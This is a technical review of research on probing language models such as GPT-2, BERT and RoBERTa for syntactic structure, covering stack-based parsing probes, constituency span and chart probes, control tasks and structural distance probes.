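In the recurrent neural network grammars of Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, each parse gives its own prediction of the next word, so a parse becomes less probable relative to the others when a word arrives that it made unlikely. GPT-2 makes one prediction for all the parses, so only the probe's later actions can change their ranking. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, warn of label bias in parsers of this kind, which score past decisions independently of future words. Suppose two parses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 when a new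 word arrives. The probabilities of the possible actions always sum to one, so the continuations of the first parse still share 0.8 between them, however badly the word fits. They can rank below those of the second parse only if the 0.8 is split among many continuations.

Zhou and colleagues avoid this with an incremental parser that uses no stack and rescores every possible link after each word. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a masked language model, on sentences with the later words masked, and used its link scores to compute a probability for every dependency tree of the right length.

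### Parsing results in GPT-2

Eisape and colleagues used two measures. Action perplexity shows how uncertain a probe is about the correct next action. It is 1 for a probe that is always certain and right, and 3 for one that gives the three actions equal probability. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words to which the search assigns the correct head.

The MLP probe parsed better than both the geometric probe and the no-stack probe, although the no-stack probe had the best perplexity of the three. Eisape and colleagues took this as support for the view that GPT-2 uses a stack. They assumed that GPT-2 is a good incremental parser, and reasoned that the probe that parses best is the best current model of how GPT-2 parses. On this view, GPT-2's parsing may be "stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based".

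The design of the probes may also explain both results. After both step 4 and step 8 in the table, the MLP probe receives the hidden states of "near" and "dog". GPT-2 never changes the states of earlier words, so the two inputs are identical and the probe must give the same probabilities. At best, it can split the probability evenly between GEN and RIGHT-ARC. This happens whenever a word's right-hand dependent has right-hand dependents of its own. The no-stack probe can distinguish the two situations using its record of past actions, which improves its perplexity regardless of what GPT-2 encodes.

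Perplexity is computed for each action given the correct earlier actions, but a parser has to build on its own predictions. The MLP probe gains an advantage during this search because its search program keeps an exact record of which words remain on the stack. The no-stack probe has to infer this with a small recurrent network trained only on correct action sequences, so its lower parsing score may reflect the probe's own errors in tracking the stack.

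### "Even though the band left the party"

In this prefix, "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause, as in "even though the band left the party went on". Psycholinguists call this an NP/Z ambiguity, because "left" has either a noun phrase or nothing (zero) as its complement.

Eisape and colleagues compared verbs like "left" with verbs like "performed", which they treated as unable to take an object here. Both versions of GPT-2 assigned higher surprisal to a continuation such as "went on" after "left". Unexpectedly, the verb did not affect surprisal for continuations that fit the object reading. The MLP probe's preferences partly matched this behaviour. At the step that determines whether "party" attaches to the verb, the probe leaned towards the zero reading when the verb was intransitive.

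In a second test, each probe scored both parses with endings that fit them and endings that didn't. All three probes gave a parse lower probability when the ending contradicted it, and the effect was largest for the MLP probe. The probes score the attachment of "party" before they receive the ending, so the difference must come from actions they predict afterwards.

The arc-standard labels make the first result harder to interpret. RIGHT-ARC after "party" attaches it to "left" as the object. GEN leaves "party" on the stack, but it may still be the object. In "even though the band left the party that was raging", for example, "party" is the object, yet the parser has to choose GEN because "party" must collect its relative clause before it can attach. The label therefore depends both on what "party" attaches to and on whether its phrase is finished. Arc-eager, another common system, would attach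 "party" to "left" immediately, with or without the relative clause. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that arc-eager or another set of actions may suit language models better.

More recent work has found the same attachment decision in much larger models. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A linear probe, given only the hidden states of a noun phrase like "the deer", learned to distinguish objects, as in "hunted the deer it ran", from subjects, as in "slept the deer ran". Ding then tested the probe on noun phrases that followed a comma, which it had never seen in training. It was right 96% to 99% of the time in all seven models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The test with commas shows that the probe wasn't relying on missing punctuation. The probe also classified "the deer" correctly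 as a subject in "hunted, the deer ran", so it wasn't simply recognising the verb.

This probe works without a parser, but it recovers only one binary distinction, from the states of the noun phrase itself. The states of "the deer" are the same whether the next word is "ran" or "it", so they still encode the object reading after "ran" has ruled it out. A stack parser that corrected this misreading would remove the object attachment from memory. If the model keeps an up-to-date stack, that stack must be encoded in the states of later words.

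### The stack outside the model

The MLP probe gets the top of the stack from a conventional program, not from GPT-2. The program adds and removes words according to the actions the probe predicts, then gives the probe GPT-2's hidden states for the top two. When "barked" arrives, these are the states of "dog" and "barked". GPT-2 need not encode that "near" and "gate" have left the stack, because the program has already removed them. The probe only has to predict whether the two words are linked, which is the head and, as far as it can, whether to wait.

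Good parsing by this probe therefore shows that it can read attachments between pairs of words from the hidden states. A model could provide that information without storing a stack. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied garden-path sentences by applying the probe, without a stack parser, to Pythia-70m's hidden states for pairs of words.

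The comparison with the no-stack probe doesn't answer this objection, because that probe lacks both the stack and direct access to the relevant pair of words. A fairer comparison would use a probe that has access to the word pairs but no stack. It could score every pair of words in the prefix and combine the scores into a tree, much as the parser of Zhou and colleagues does. If it parsed as well as the MLP probe, there would be no reason to conclude that GPT-2 represents a stack.

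Researchers could also run the MLP probe and its stack on GPT-2's initial word vectors, which contain no information about context. That would show how much of the score comes from the program and from general knowledge of words, such as the fact that "the" usually depends on a noun to its right. Control tasks would also help because the probe is large. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that the probe is a potential confound but rely on the variety of their analyses to address this.

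The same objection applies to their edits to GPT-2's hidden states, because these also concern pairwise attachments. The edits changed GPT-2's predictions as expected only when they were made with the MLP probe.

### Decoding the stack from one word

A stricter test would predict the whole stack from only the current word's hidden state, without a program to keep track of earlier actions. Separate probes could predict the stack's depth, its top item, its second item, and so on.

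The labels should describe the stack just after the current word joins it. At "gate", the stack is "dog, near, the, gate", whatever comes next. A label taken after the arcs at steps 7 to 9 would be correct only if nothing else attaches to "gate". The words so far don't determine this, because the sentence could continue "the gate that squeaks".

The choice of test positions also matters. In "the dog near the gate barked", the stack after "the dog near the" contains the last three words, so a probe that only recovered recent words would look successful. At "barked", the stack contains "dog" and "barked" but no longer contains the nearer noun, "gate". A probe that identified "dog" there, and did so across many sentences with different distances and distracting nouns, would provide much better evidence.

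Failure would be harder to interpret. A model that stores the lower stack items only at earlier tokens, like the two-layer bracket network of Yao and colleagues, would fail the full test even though it has all the information a stack would hold.

No published study appears to have run this test on a pretrained language model. The nearest results come from small models trained on artificial languages. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, decoded counts of open brackets from each token's hidden state. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) reports selectivity scores for linear probes on languages called Shuffle-k. A Shuffle-k language has k types of bracket. Each type must balance separately, but the types may overlap, as in "( [ ) ]". Selectivity was 48.8%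 with one type of bracket, and 85.8% for one of the counts with six types.

These probes use only the current token, and together the counts are all the memory that the language requires. But the counts don't record the order in which the brackets opened, as a stack would. The control is also weak, because the control probe was trained on permuted labels but tested on the real ones, so it would have scored badly however well it could memorise. The reported selectivity therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that the probe itself learned much of the task.

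Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied properly nested brackets, where order does matter. Their transformers had two layers with one attention head each. A probe could decode depth from the hidden states, but on strings longer or deeper than those in training, it preserved only some of the ranking of depths and got the values wrong. Sharma and colleagues read the top of the stack mainly from the attention pattern. In their largest standard models, closing brackets directed at least 98% of their second-layer attention to the top of the stack, which is close to what the second layer of Yao and colleagues' network does.

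English phrases have received less attention. *How LSTM Encodes Syntax* (2020) looked for the nesting depth of noun and verb phrases in the current state of an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. Some components of the state grew with depth, but none encoded it cleanly. The network's input also included labelled brackets such as "(NN", so it didn't have to infer the structure from words.

A transformer can also be built with a stack. *Pushdown Layers* (2023) adds a tape, which GPT-2 lacks, to record the depth of every earlier word. The model updates the tape whenever it attaches a new word.

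### Left-corner actions

Successfully decoding arc-standard actions from a model doesn't show that the model works bottom-up, because another parser's actions might be just as easy to decode. The left-corner parser is an obvious candidate, since it needs so little memory.

Labels for a left-corner probe could come from a constituency treebank. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* defines four actions for binary trees. SHIFT puts a word on the stack as a new item, while SCAN uses it to fill the gap in the fragment on top. PREDICTION takes a finished phrase as the first child of a larger one and leaves a gap for the second child. COMPOSITION does the same and immediately attaches the larger phrase to the fragment below. For the example sentence, three parsers would give these labels:

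| Word | Arc-standard arcs after the word | Left-corner actions at the word | Phrases that a top-down parser opens before the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | none | SHIFT, PREDICTION | S, NP, NP |
| dog | LEFT-ARC | SCAN, PREDICTION | none |
| near | none | SHIFT, COMPOSITION | PP |
| the | none | SHIFT, COMPOSITION | NP |
| gate | LEFT-ARC, RIGHT-ARC, RIGHT-ARC | SCAN, PREDICTION | none |
| barked | LEFT-ARC, RIGHT-ARC | SCAN | VP |

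Left-corner labels are convenient for probing because every word except the last has exactly two actions, and each is a choice between two options. Researchers can also obtain these labels by transforming the grammar. *Robust Probabilistic Predictive Syntactic Processing* rewrites a grammar so that an ordinary top-down parser using the new rules follows the left-corner strategy. Researchers could then reuse their tools for top-down actions.

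If the labels include phrase types, some will depend on words that the model hasn't processed. After "dog", the parser predicts a larger noun phrase if "near" comes next, but a sentence if "barked" does. The problem is worse for top-down labels. *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening* gives the example "Mary eats apples daily", where a top-down count at "eats" already includes a node for "daily". A speaker may know that "daily" is coming, but a listener or an autoregressive model has only the words so far. A fair test would compare the probe's probabilities with how often each continuation occurs, or apply the probe one word later.

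Dependency treebanks raise a further difficulty. Noji and Miyao (2014), in *Left-corner Transitions on Dependency Parsing*, define six left-corner actions for dependency trees, with a dummy node standing in for a word that the parser expects. Two action sequences can produce the same tree. For "dogs chase cats", one sequence groups the words as ((dogs chase) cats) and the other as (dogs (chase cats)). Their procedure for deriving the correct actions always picks the first, whereas a standard constituency tree uses the second grouping. A left-corner probe trained on dependency trees could therefore have different labels from one trained on constituency trees, even for the same sentence.

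To distinguish the parsers, a test set needs sentences on which their memories grow differently. Noji and Miyao compared the three dependency systems by counting the unconnected pieces on the stack. The last row follows Abney and Johnson's analysis of constituency parsing:

| | Left-branching | Right-branching | Centre-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-standard | constant | grows | grows |
| Arc-eager | constant | grows for some trees | grows for some trees |
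| Left-corner | constant | constant | grows |
| Top-down | grows | constant | grows |

The phrase "big pretty blue flowers" distinguishes the left-corner parser from both arc systems. Just before "flowers", arc-standard and arc-eager hold three unconnected adjectives, while the left-corner parser has already joined them under one dummy node. "Kim's brother's friend's car" distinguishes the left-corner parser from the top-down parser, which must open a noun phrase for every owner before it reads "Kim". Centre embedding can also distinguish the left-corner parser from arc-eager, as in "saw friends from Ohio with hats", where the friends have the hats. Every link in this phrase runs from left to right, so arc-eager keeps a single connected piece, but the left-corner parser needs a second piece after "friends".

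No published study appears to have decoded left-corner actions from a pretrained transformer. The closest evidence comes from brain recordings and from models with a built-in parsing strategy. *Computational Models to Study Language Processing in the Human Brain* (2024), a survey, cites a correlation between left-corner steps and activity in the left anterior temporal lobe 350 to 500 milliseconds after a word begins, but considers bottom-up parsing the best supported overall. Coopmans and colleagues instead found that top-down steps fit best. These comparisons all use the number of parser steps at each word, which is much less specific than the contents of a stack.

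*Modeling Human Sentence Processing with Left-Corner Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Yoshida, Noji and Oseki, 2021) compared how well surprisal from left-corner and top-down grammars predicted eye-tracking times for 218 sentences in Japanese, which has many left-branching structures. Adding the left-corner model's surprisal to the top-down model's improved the predictions significantly, but the reverse did not. The left-corner grammars also worked well with a small beam. A top-down parser must open all the phrases in a left-branching structure before its first word, so it needs a wide beam to cover the possible numbers of phrases. Timkey and colleagues found that left-corner grammars also predicted English reading times for ordinary sentences better than top-down grammars at every beam width.

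These results concern human reading and come from networks trained with parse trees. Yoshida and colleagues also used a different left-corner parser from the one in the table. Theirs delays attachment, and they chose it because an earlier neural parser with eager attachment had needed an extremely large beam to reach reasonable accuracy. Its stack grows on right-branching sentences, as a bottom-up parser's does, so a probe could not distinguish it from a bottom-up parser on those sentences by stack depth alone.

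## Probes for labelled spans and chart entries in pretrained models

Linear probes can recover most of a sentence's constituency tree from the hidden states of BERT and similar models. Unlike the best GPT-2 probe in the previous section, they don't need a parser to keep track of earlier decisions. But a chart also gives weights to phrases left out of the final tree, and existing probes of pretrained models almost never test for those.

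### Labelling a known phrase

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced a design called edge probing. The probe receives the position of a true constituent and has to name its type. In one of their examples the span is "is a global brand", part of a longer sentence, and the correct answer is VP. The procedure has four steps:

1. The frozen language model processes the whole sentence.
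2. The probe takes the hidden states of the words inside the span and passes each through a learned linear map.
3. It combines them into a weighted average, with weights that it also learns, so a span of any length becomes one vector.
4. A two-layer neural network turns this vector into a separate yes-or-no probability for each label.

The average includes only the hidden states inside the span, so any information the probe gets about the rest of the sentence must come from those states.

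Tenney and colleagues compared each model with its own initial word vectors, which carry no context. The scores for constituent labels, in F1, were:

| Model | Initial word vectors | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| GPT | 65.1 | 84.6 |
| BERT-base | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| BERT-large | 69.0 | 87.0 |

ELMo combines two recurrent networks that read in opposite directions. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, is the only autoregressive transformer among these models, and it comes within about two points of the BERT model of similar size. The task suits GPT because it has processed the whole phrase by the last word and doesn't have to predict whether the phrase ends there.

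Context adds 15 to 20 points, mostly from nearby words. When Tenney and colleagues gave the probe ELMo's initial vectors for each word and its two neighbours on each side, it did as well on constituents as it did with the full ELMo. The first word or two of a span often indicate its label. For example, "near the gate" starts with a preposition and "the gate" with a determiner.

A chart entry combines the probability that a span is a constituent with the probability that it has a certain label if it is one. Edge probing tests only the second. For "the dog near the gate barked", the researcher would give the probe the six spans that are constituents, out of 21 in the chart, and the probe would only have to label them.

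### The smallest phrase around two words

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict the label of the lowest common ancestor of any two words in a sentence from their concatenated hidden states. The probe's input did not mark where phrases begin and end. They chose constituency trees because dependency trees lose many phrases. In the Penn Treebank, only 54% of the constituency spans also appear in the dependency trees.

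The six words of the example make 15 pairs. The five pairs that include "barked" give S, the two that pair "near" with either word of "the gate" give PP, and the other eight give NP. The task also pairs each word with itself, and the answer is then the smallest phrase that contains the word.

In real text, most word pairs are far apart, and their lowest common ancestor is near the top of the tree and has some kind of sentence label. Arps and colleagues therefore included more examples of rare phrase types in their training sample of 100,000 pairs, setting each label's share halfway between its natural share and an equal share for all 28 labels.

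With RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT, the probe was right for 84.4% of pairs. A probe given only the left word's state reached 66.5%, about 18 points lower, and one given only the right word's state reached 40.8%. English trees mostly branch to the right, so the left word is usually closer to the shared phrase. For instance, "near" is an immediate part of PP[3,5], while "gate" is one level further down.

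Some of the remaining accuracy also comes from easy cases. All the models did better on pairs further apart, which usually meet at S, and the probes identified these pairs partly from information about word position.

The labels don't correspond to chart cells either. "Dog" and the second "the" share an NP that runs from word 1 to word 5, so the cell for words 2 to 4 is empty. The probe predicts the type of phrase but not where it starts and ends. For two adjacent words, the shared phrase is also the innermost open phrase on a top-down stack, so a correct prediction is as much evidence for a stack as for a chart.

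### A tree from one label per word

Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues (2020), in *Parsing as Pretraining*, probed for the complete tree. They used an encoding that turns a tree into one label per word, with three parts:

- the number of constituents that contain both this word and the next, written as a change from the previous word's number
- the label of the smallest of those constituents
- the label of any phrase that consists of this word alone

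For the example, the labels are:

| Word | Constituents shared with next word | Change | Smallest shared | One-word phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 3 | NP | |
| dog | 2 | −1 | NP | |
| near | 3 | +1 | PP | |
| the | 4 | +1 | NP | |
| gate | 1 | −3 | S | |
| barked | | | | VP |

Rebuilding the tree starts with the lowest count, which is 1, between "gate" and "barked". S splits there into "the dog near the gate" and "barked". Within the first part, the lowest count is 2, after "dog", so an NP splits there into "the dog" and "near the gate". The count of 3 between "the" and "dog" makes them an NP. Within "near the gate", the lowest count is 3, after "near", so a PP splits there into "near" and "the gate", and the count of 4 makes "the gate" an NP. The word "barked" gets its own VP.

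The counts are the top-down stack's depths again, so the change of −3 at "gate" reflects the three phrases that end there.

One wrongly predicted change shifts every later count. If the probe predicted 0 instead of +1 at "near", the counts would become 3, 2, 2, 3 and 0, and "gate" and "barked" would share no constituent. Vilares and colleagues repair some inconsistent outputs with fixed rules. For example, when two boundaries give different labels to the same phrase, the rules keep the first label.

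Their main probe was a single linear layer that predicted each word's label from its frozen vector. For comparison, they replaced it with a two-layer LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. The labelled F1 scores on the Penn Treebank were:

| Frozen word vectors | Linear probe | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.9 | 80.7 |
| FastText (no context) | 41.4 | 89.0 |
| ELMo | 69.7 | 92.5 |
| BERT | 78.2 | 92.2 |

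The LSTM parsed better with random vectors than the linear probe did with BERT's. It had learned to parse by itself, using the vectors only to tell the words apart. We would therefore learn very little about BERT from a score of 92.2 if its vectors were passed through such a network. The linear probe's scores, however, differ clearly between models.

Arps and colleagues used almost the same encoding, but trained a separate linear classifier for each of its three parts. Their classifiers also received the states of both adjacent words, from every third layer of the 12-layer models. The resulting trees scored 82.6 F1 for RoBERTa and 80.4 for BERT, compared with 51.4 for a version of BERT with random weights. Vilares and colleagues had scored 78.2 for BERT. The small gain may come from the additional input, since the earlier probe received only one word's state from the last layer.

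The trees also differed from model to model. When Arps and colleagues trained the probe twice on RoBERTa, the two sets of trees agreed at 96.3 F1. But the probe's sentence scores for RoBERTa and XLNet, which also has access to words on both sides, had a correlation of only 0.52, so sentences that were easy with one model were often not easy with the other. A probe that built its trees mainly from word identities would probably make more similar mistakes with both models.

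### Random labels and random weights

In one of two checks on their probes, Arps and colleagues measured selectivity, because a probe might memorise answers. They used a control task in which every pair of word types had a fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising it.

The other worry is that a probe might succeed using the words alone, without any learned processing. The random-weights baseline keeps BERT's architecture and trained initial word vectors but randomises all the layers above them. These layers still mix information between words, but training has not shaped how they do it.

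Arps and colleagues applied both checks to two further tasks. In one, the probe predicts whether a word begins, continues or ends its smallest phrase, or makes up a phrase alone. The harder version also asks for the phrase's label. The results for RoBERTa, in percentages and percentage points, were:

| Task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest common ancestor | 84.4 | 24.5 | 59.9 | 57.9 |
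| Position in phrase | 95.9 | 79.0 | 16.9 | 68.6 |
| Position and phrase label | 90.7 | 76.5 | 14.2 | 52.0 |

The control tasks differ in how easily a probe can memorise them, so the higher selectivity for common ancestors is not good evidence that RoBERTa encodes them much more clearly than positions in phrases. The control for the two position tasks gives each word type one random label, and a linear probe can memorise many of those. The control for common ancestors uses pairs of word types, which are far more numerous, so it is harder to memorise, and this raises selectivity. Arps and colleagues point out this difference.

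The random-weights column is more informative. Even without trained layers, the probe predicts the common ancestor correctly 58% of the time and produces trees that score 51.4 F1. Training adds roughly 26 points to the ancestor accuracy and 31 to the tree score. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the baseline randomises BERT while the headline figures come from RoBERTa. This hardly matters for trees, as BERT itself scores 29 points above the baseline.

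Pretrained models don't always beat random weights. *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (2023) applied the same kind of test to dependency trees in many languages. Canine-c did worse than the random baseline in every language except Chinese. Multilingual BERT beat XLM-RoBERTa when both were frozen, although XLM-RoBERTa is usually better after further training on a task. These scores measure how easily a simple probe can read off the syntax, which isn't the same as how much syntax a model has learned.

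### Syntax or meaning

In "the dog near the gate barked", a probe could pair "barked" with "dog" using meaning alone, because dogs bark and gates don't. Neither of the checks above rules this out, since a trained model's hidden states contain a lot of information about meaning.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English test sentences with made-up words that had regular English endings, keeping the parse trees the same. They then tested two probes, trained on normal text, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The probes predicted distances in dependency trees, not labelled spans, but the objection applies to both kinds of probe.

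Every model did worse on the made-up words. With one probe, the share of correct links between words fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline with context-free word vectors. The results were weaker with the other probe, which was scored by correlation with the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

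Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the problem might be in the probes, which were trained on text where meaning was a useful clue. Training the probes on nonsense as well would be a fairer test, but it would have required more made-up words than the study had.

Arps and colleagues ran such a test for constituents, using real words. They replaced up to two thirds of the words in the treebank with words that occurred elsewhere in the same grammatical setting, meaning the same part of speech, the same relation to the head and the same kinds of dependents. "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old" became "Mesnil Vitulli, 9.76 beers state-owned". RoBERTa had probably met nearly all of these words in training, unlike the made-up ones. For the lowest common ancestor, the accuracies were:

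| Words replaced in training text | Words replaced in test text | RoBERTa | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 84.4 | 57.9 |
| one third | one third | 78.9 | 52.7 |
| two thirds | none | 78.6 | 49.1 |
| two thirds | two thirds | 73.7 | 48.5 |

From the first row to the last, RoBERTa loses 10.7 points and the random-weights model loses 9.4, so RoBERTa's lead shrinks only from 26.5 points to 25.2. Most of the drop seems to come from losing clues in the words themselves, such as which words tend to occur together, rather than from losing anything the trained layers add. This is good evidence that the trained layers encode phrase structure even when a sentence makes no sense.

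This result doesn't show that probes trained on normal text ignore meaning. Arps and colleagues report no results for a probe trained on normal sentences and tested on nonsense, the combination Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used. Arps and colleagues also found that their position-in-phrase probes relied on largely different components of the hidden states once the words had been replaced, so the ordinary probes may well use meaning when it is available. The replacements also preserve parts of speech and leave at least a third of the words unchanged. A determiner still comes before a noun, for example, and a probe can infer much of the phrase structure from clues like that.

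### Empty cells and rival phrases

Even if RoBERTa's hidden states encode most of the constituency tree, a probe for a chart would have to look for entries that are not in the finished tree.

A probe for chart entries would first have to cover every cell. The supervised parser in *What's Going On in Neural Constituency Parsers?* (Gaddy, Stern and Klein, 2018) shows how this might work. It scores every label for every span, including an "empty" label for spans that are not constituents, and then searches for the best tree. When Gaddy and colleagues dropped the search and independently assigned each span its highest-scoring label, F1 was 92.20, compared with 92.22 with the search, and the labels formed a valid tree for 94.5% of sentences.

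They trained their network to parse using treebanks, so the result isn't about language models. But a linear span probe could score every cell the same way, with "empty" as one of its labels. Because no search would force the cells to form a consistent tree, the probe would show how far the hidden states alone specify one.

Accuracy over all cells would be an even worse measure than in the six-word example. For a 25-word sentence with a binary tree, a probe that called every span of two or more words empty would be right 92% of the time. Testing near misses would be more revealing. For example, "dog near the gate" ends where a real phrase ends but starts one word too late.

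Even a probe that passed this test would have recovered only a tree, because treebank labels mark each span as present or absent. Parley's ambiguous sentence "I saw him with the binoculars" would be a better test. In a grammar with the rule VP → VP PP, the reading in which the speaker has the binoculars contains VP[2,3], "saw him", and the other reading contains NP[3,6], "him with the binoculars". These spans overlap but neither contains the other, so no tree can include both.

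If the grammar gives a sentence's two readings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the chart contains the competing phrases with those weights. The probe should therefore be trained on the span marginals from the inside-outside algorithm, and its outputs should match them for competing phrases in sentences outside its training data. It should also do better than a second probe that receives only the words and the most probable tree, since these may be enough to guess many of the weights.

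Nobody has the true probabilistic grammar of English, and two reasonable grammars can give the same span different marginal probabilities. A mismatch between a probe's output and one grammar's marginals could therefore mean that the model has no chart or that it has a chart for another grammar. This problem doesn't arise when a model is trained on artificial text from a grammar the researchers wrote, and researchers have probed such models for the marginals directly.

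Ordinary marginals would suit RoBERTa, which sees the whole sentence. For GPT-2, the targets should come from a prefix chart, because its state at "him" can't reflect the later words "with the binoculars".

Decoding an entry from the ends of its span wouldn't show that the model stores the entry there. Gaddy and colleagues trained a new classifier on their parser's frozen span vectors to predict the label of each span's parent constituent. It was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the best guess from the span's own label. A span's vector can therefore contain a lot of information about the spans around it. To test for storage at the ends, a researcher would need to check whether PP[3,5] is easier to decode from "near" and "gate" than from other words in the sentence.

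No published study appears to have run a probe with all these features on a large pretrained language model.

### Chart parsing without training a probe

Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, filled in every cell of a chart from a pretrained model without training any weights. They used attention instead of hidden states. For each word, an attention head produces a distribution over the words of the sentence, and Kim and colleagues assumed that these distributions would be similar for words in the same phrase.

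An earlier method, which *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020) introduced, compares only neighbouring words and splits the sentence wherever they differ most. The chart version compares all the words in a span:

cost(i, j) = D(i, j) + min over cuts k of [cost(i, k) + cost(k+1, j)]

Here D(i, j) is the average difference between the attention patterns of every pair of words from i to j, and it is zero for single words. For "near the gate", D for the whole phrase is the same however the phrase is divided, so the choice depends on whether the attention pattern of "the" is closer to that of "gate" or "near". The algorithm outputs the tree whose spans have the lowest total D.

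For RoBERTa-large, the chart method raised unlabelled F1 on English from 33.8 to 38.6. Combining the trees from XLNet's 20 best attention heads gave 46.4, the best result with an English-only model; the previous best for this kind of method was 40.1. Two neural grammars that learn without parse trees scored higher, at 50.8 and 55.7. The chart method found more than half of the noun phrases in every language that Kim and colleagues checked, but it was weaker on verb phrases, which tend to be longer.

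The method uses some parse trees, because Kim and colleagues chose the best attention heads by testing them on hand-parsed sentences. With multilingual models, they also chose heads using English alone and applied them to eight other languages. Scores fell by several points for Korean but mostly changed little, so the choice of heads doesn't just fit the quirks of one treebank.

This chart has the same weakness as the stack in Eisape and colleagues' experiments: it is part of the researchers' program, not the model. The program takes a measure of similarity between words from the attention patterns and turns it into cells, scores and a tree. The improvement over the older method doesn't show that the model works with a chart either. Stern and colleagues compared two search procedures for their supervised span parser, one that fills a chart and one that splits the sentence greedily from the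 top down. Both parsed about equally well, and both ran outside the network that supplied the scores.

### Spans in autoregressive models

Most of these results come from models that process the whole sentence at once. There is less evidence from autoregressive models, and it is less direct. *From Partial to Strictly Incremental Constituent Parsing* (2024) built parsers on top of left-to-right language models, in some cases with the same per-word encoding that Vilares and colleagues used. The parsers attach each word to the partial tree based on the words so far. But they also have trained decoders, and the LSTM results above show that a decoder can do much of the parsing itself.

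Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, studied behaviour instead. They gave people and models such as ChatGPT a single example of a sentence with some words deleted, then asked them to do the same to a new sentence. Both tended to delete whole constituents, while a simple model based only on the words' properties and positions did not. Liu and colleagues could also reconstruct constituency trees from the deletions. So constituents affect what these models produce, which a probe alone can't establish. However, the models had the complete sentence before they answered, so we can't tell from the deletions whether they identified the constituents word by word or only at the end.

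The most recent result comes from Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, who tested 13 autoregressive models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used a probe for distances in dependency trees and applied it to questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three sentence types, the pronoun before "eat" or "ate" is one link away from the verb in the dependency tree. But the distance the probe measured between the two words was longer in the second type than in the first, and shorter in the third. It should have been the same in all three if the hidden states encoded only distance in the tree. The differences appeared in every model, at a majority of layers, and were about 5% to 20% of the usual distance.

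Chen and Chin argue that the models represent words inside a complete finite clause, such as "he ate", as a tighter unit. The sentences also differ in visible ways, including the extra "to" and the change from "him" to "he". To control for this, they kept the words the same and replaced the model's internal representation of the main verb with one from another sentence type. If the effect came only from the visible differences, this replacement should have changed nothing. In 8 of the 13 models, it shifted the pair of the pronoun and the embedded verb in one direction and the pair of "what" and the pronoun in the other, as their account predicts.

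The hidden states of these models thus appear to contain information about clauses that dependency distance does not capture. This is consistent with an encoding of constituents, but Chen and Chin did not use their probe to predict where a clause begins or ends, what its label is or how probable the alternatives are. A top-down stack containing an open clause could produce the same pattern.

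## Probes for syntactic distance

Chen and Chin measured their clause effects with a structural probe, a linear map under which the distances between word vectors approximate distances in a dependency tree. Hewitt and Manning introduced the design in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) and used it to recover most of a sentence's dependency links from BERT. Researchers cite the result in work on both parser states and constituents, but it is weak evidence for either, because distance is a property of the finished tree, and a stack parser and a chart parser produce the same tree.

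### From word vectors to a tree

The syntactic distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. In "the dog near the gate barked", "gate" and "barked" are adjacent, but the path from one to the other runs through "near" and "dog", so they are three edges apart. "Dog" and "barked" are four positions apart in the sentence and one edge apart in the tree. The full set of distances is:

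| | dog | near | the | gate | barked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| near | | | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| the | | | | 1 | 4 |
| gate | | | | | 3 |

These figures follow Stanford Dependencies, the annotation scheme that Hewitt and Manning used, in which a preposition is the head of its noun.

The probe consists of a single matrix B. It multiplies the difference between two hidden states by B and takes the squared length of the result as the predicted distance:

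distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training chooses the B that minimises the total error over a parsed corpus:

Σ over sentences of (1/n²) · Σ over i, j of | true distance(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here n is the length of the sentence, and dividing by n² stops long sentences from dominating.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones, and the example suggests a possible reason. "The", "near" and "barked" are each one edge from "dog" and two edges from one another. With plain distances, "dog" would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three separate points. Squared distances can match the tree if each edge has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, because by Pythagoras's theorem they then add up along any path.

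To turn predicted distances into a tree, a program computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. It can add the shortest links one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. With the true distances, it picks the five pairs at distance 1, which are the links of the dependency tree. These links have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to predict each word's depth from the squared length of its vector. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent.

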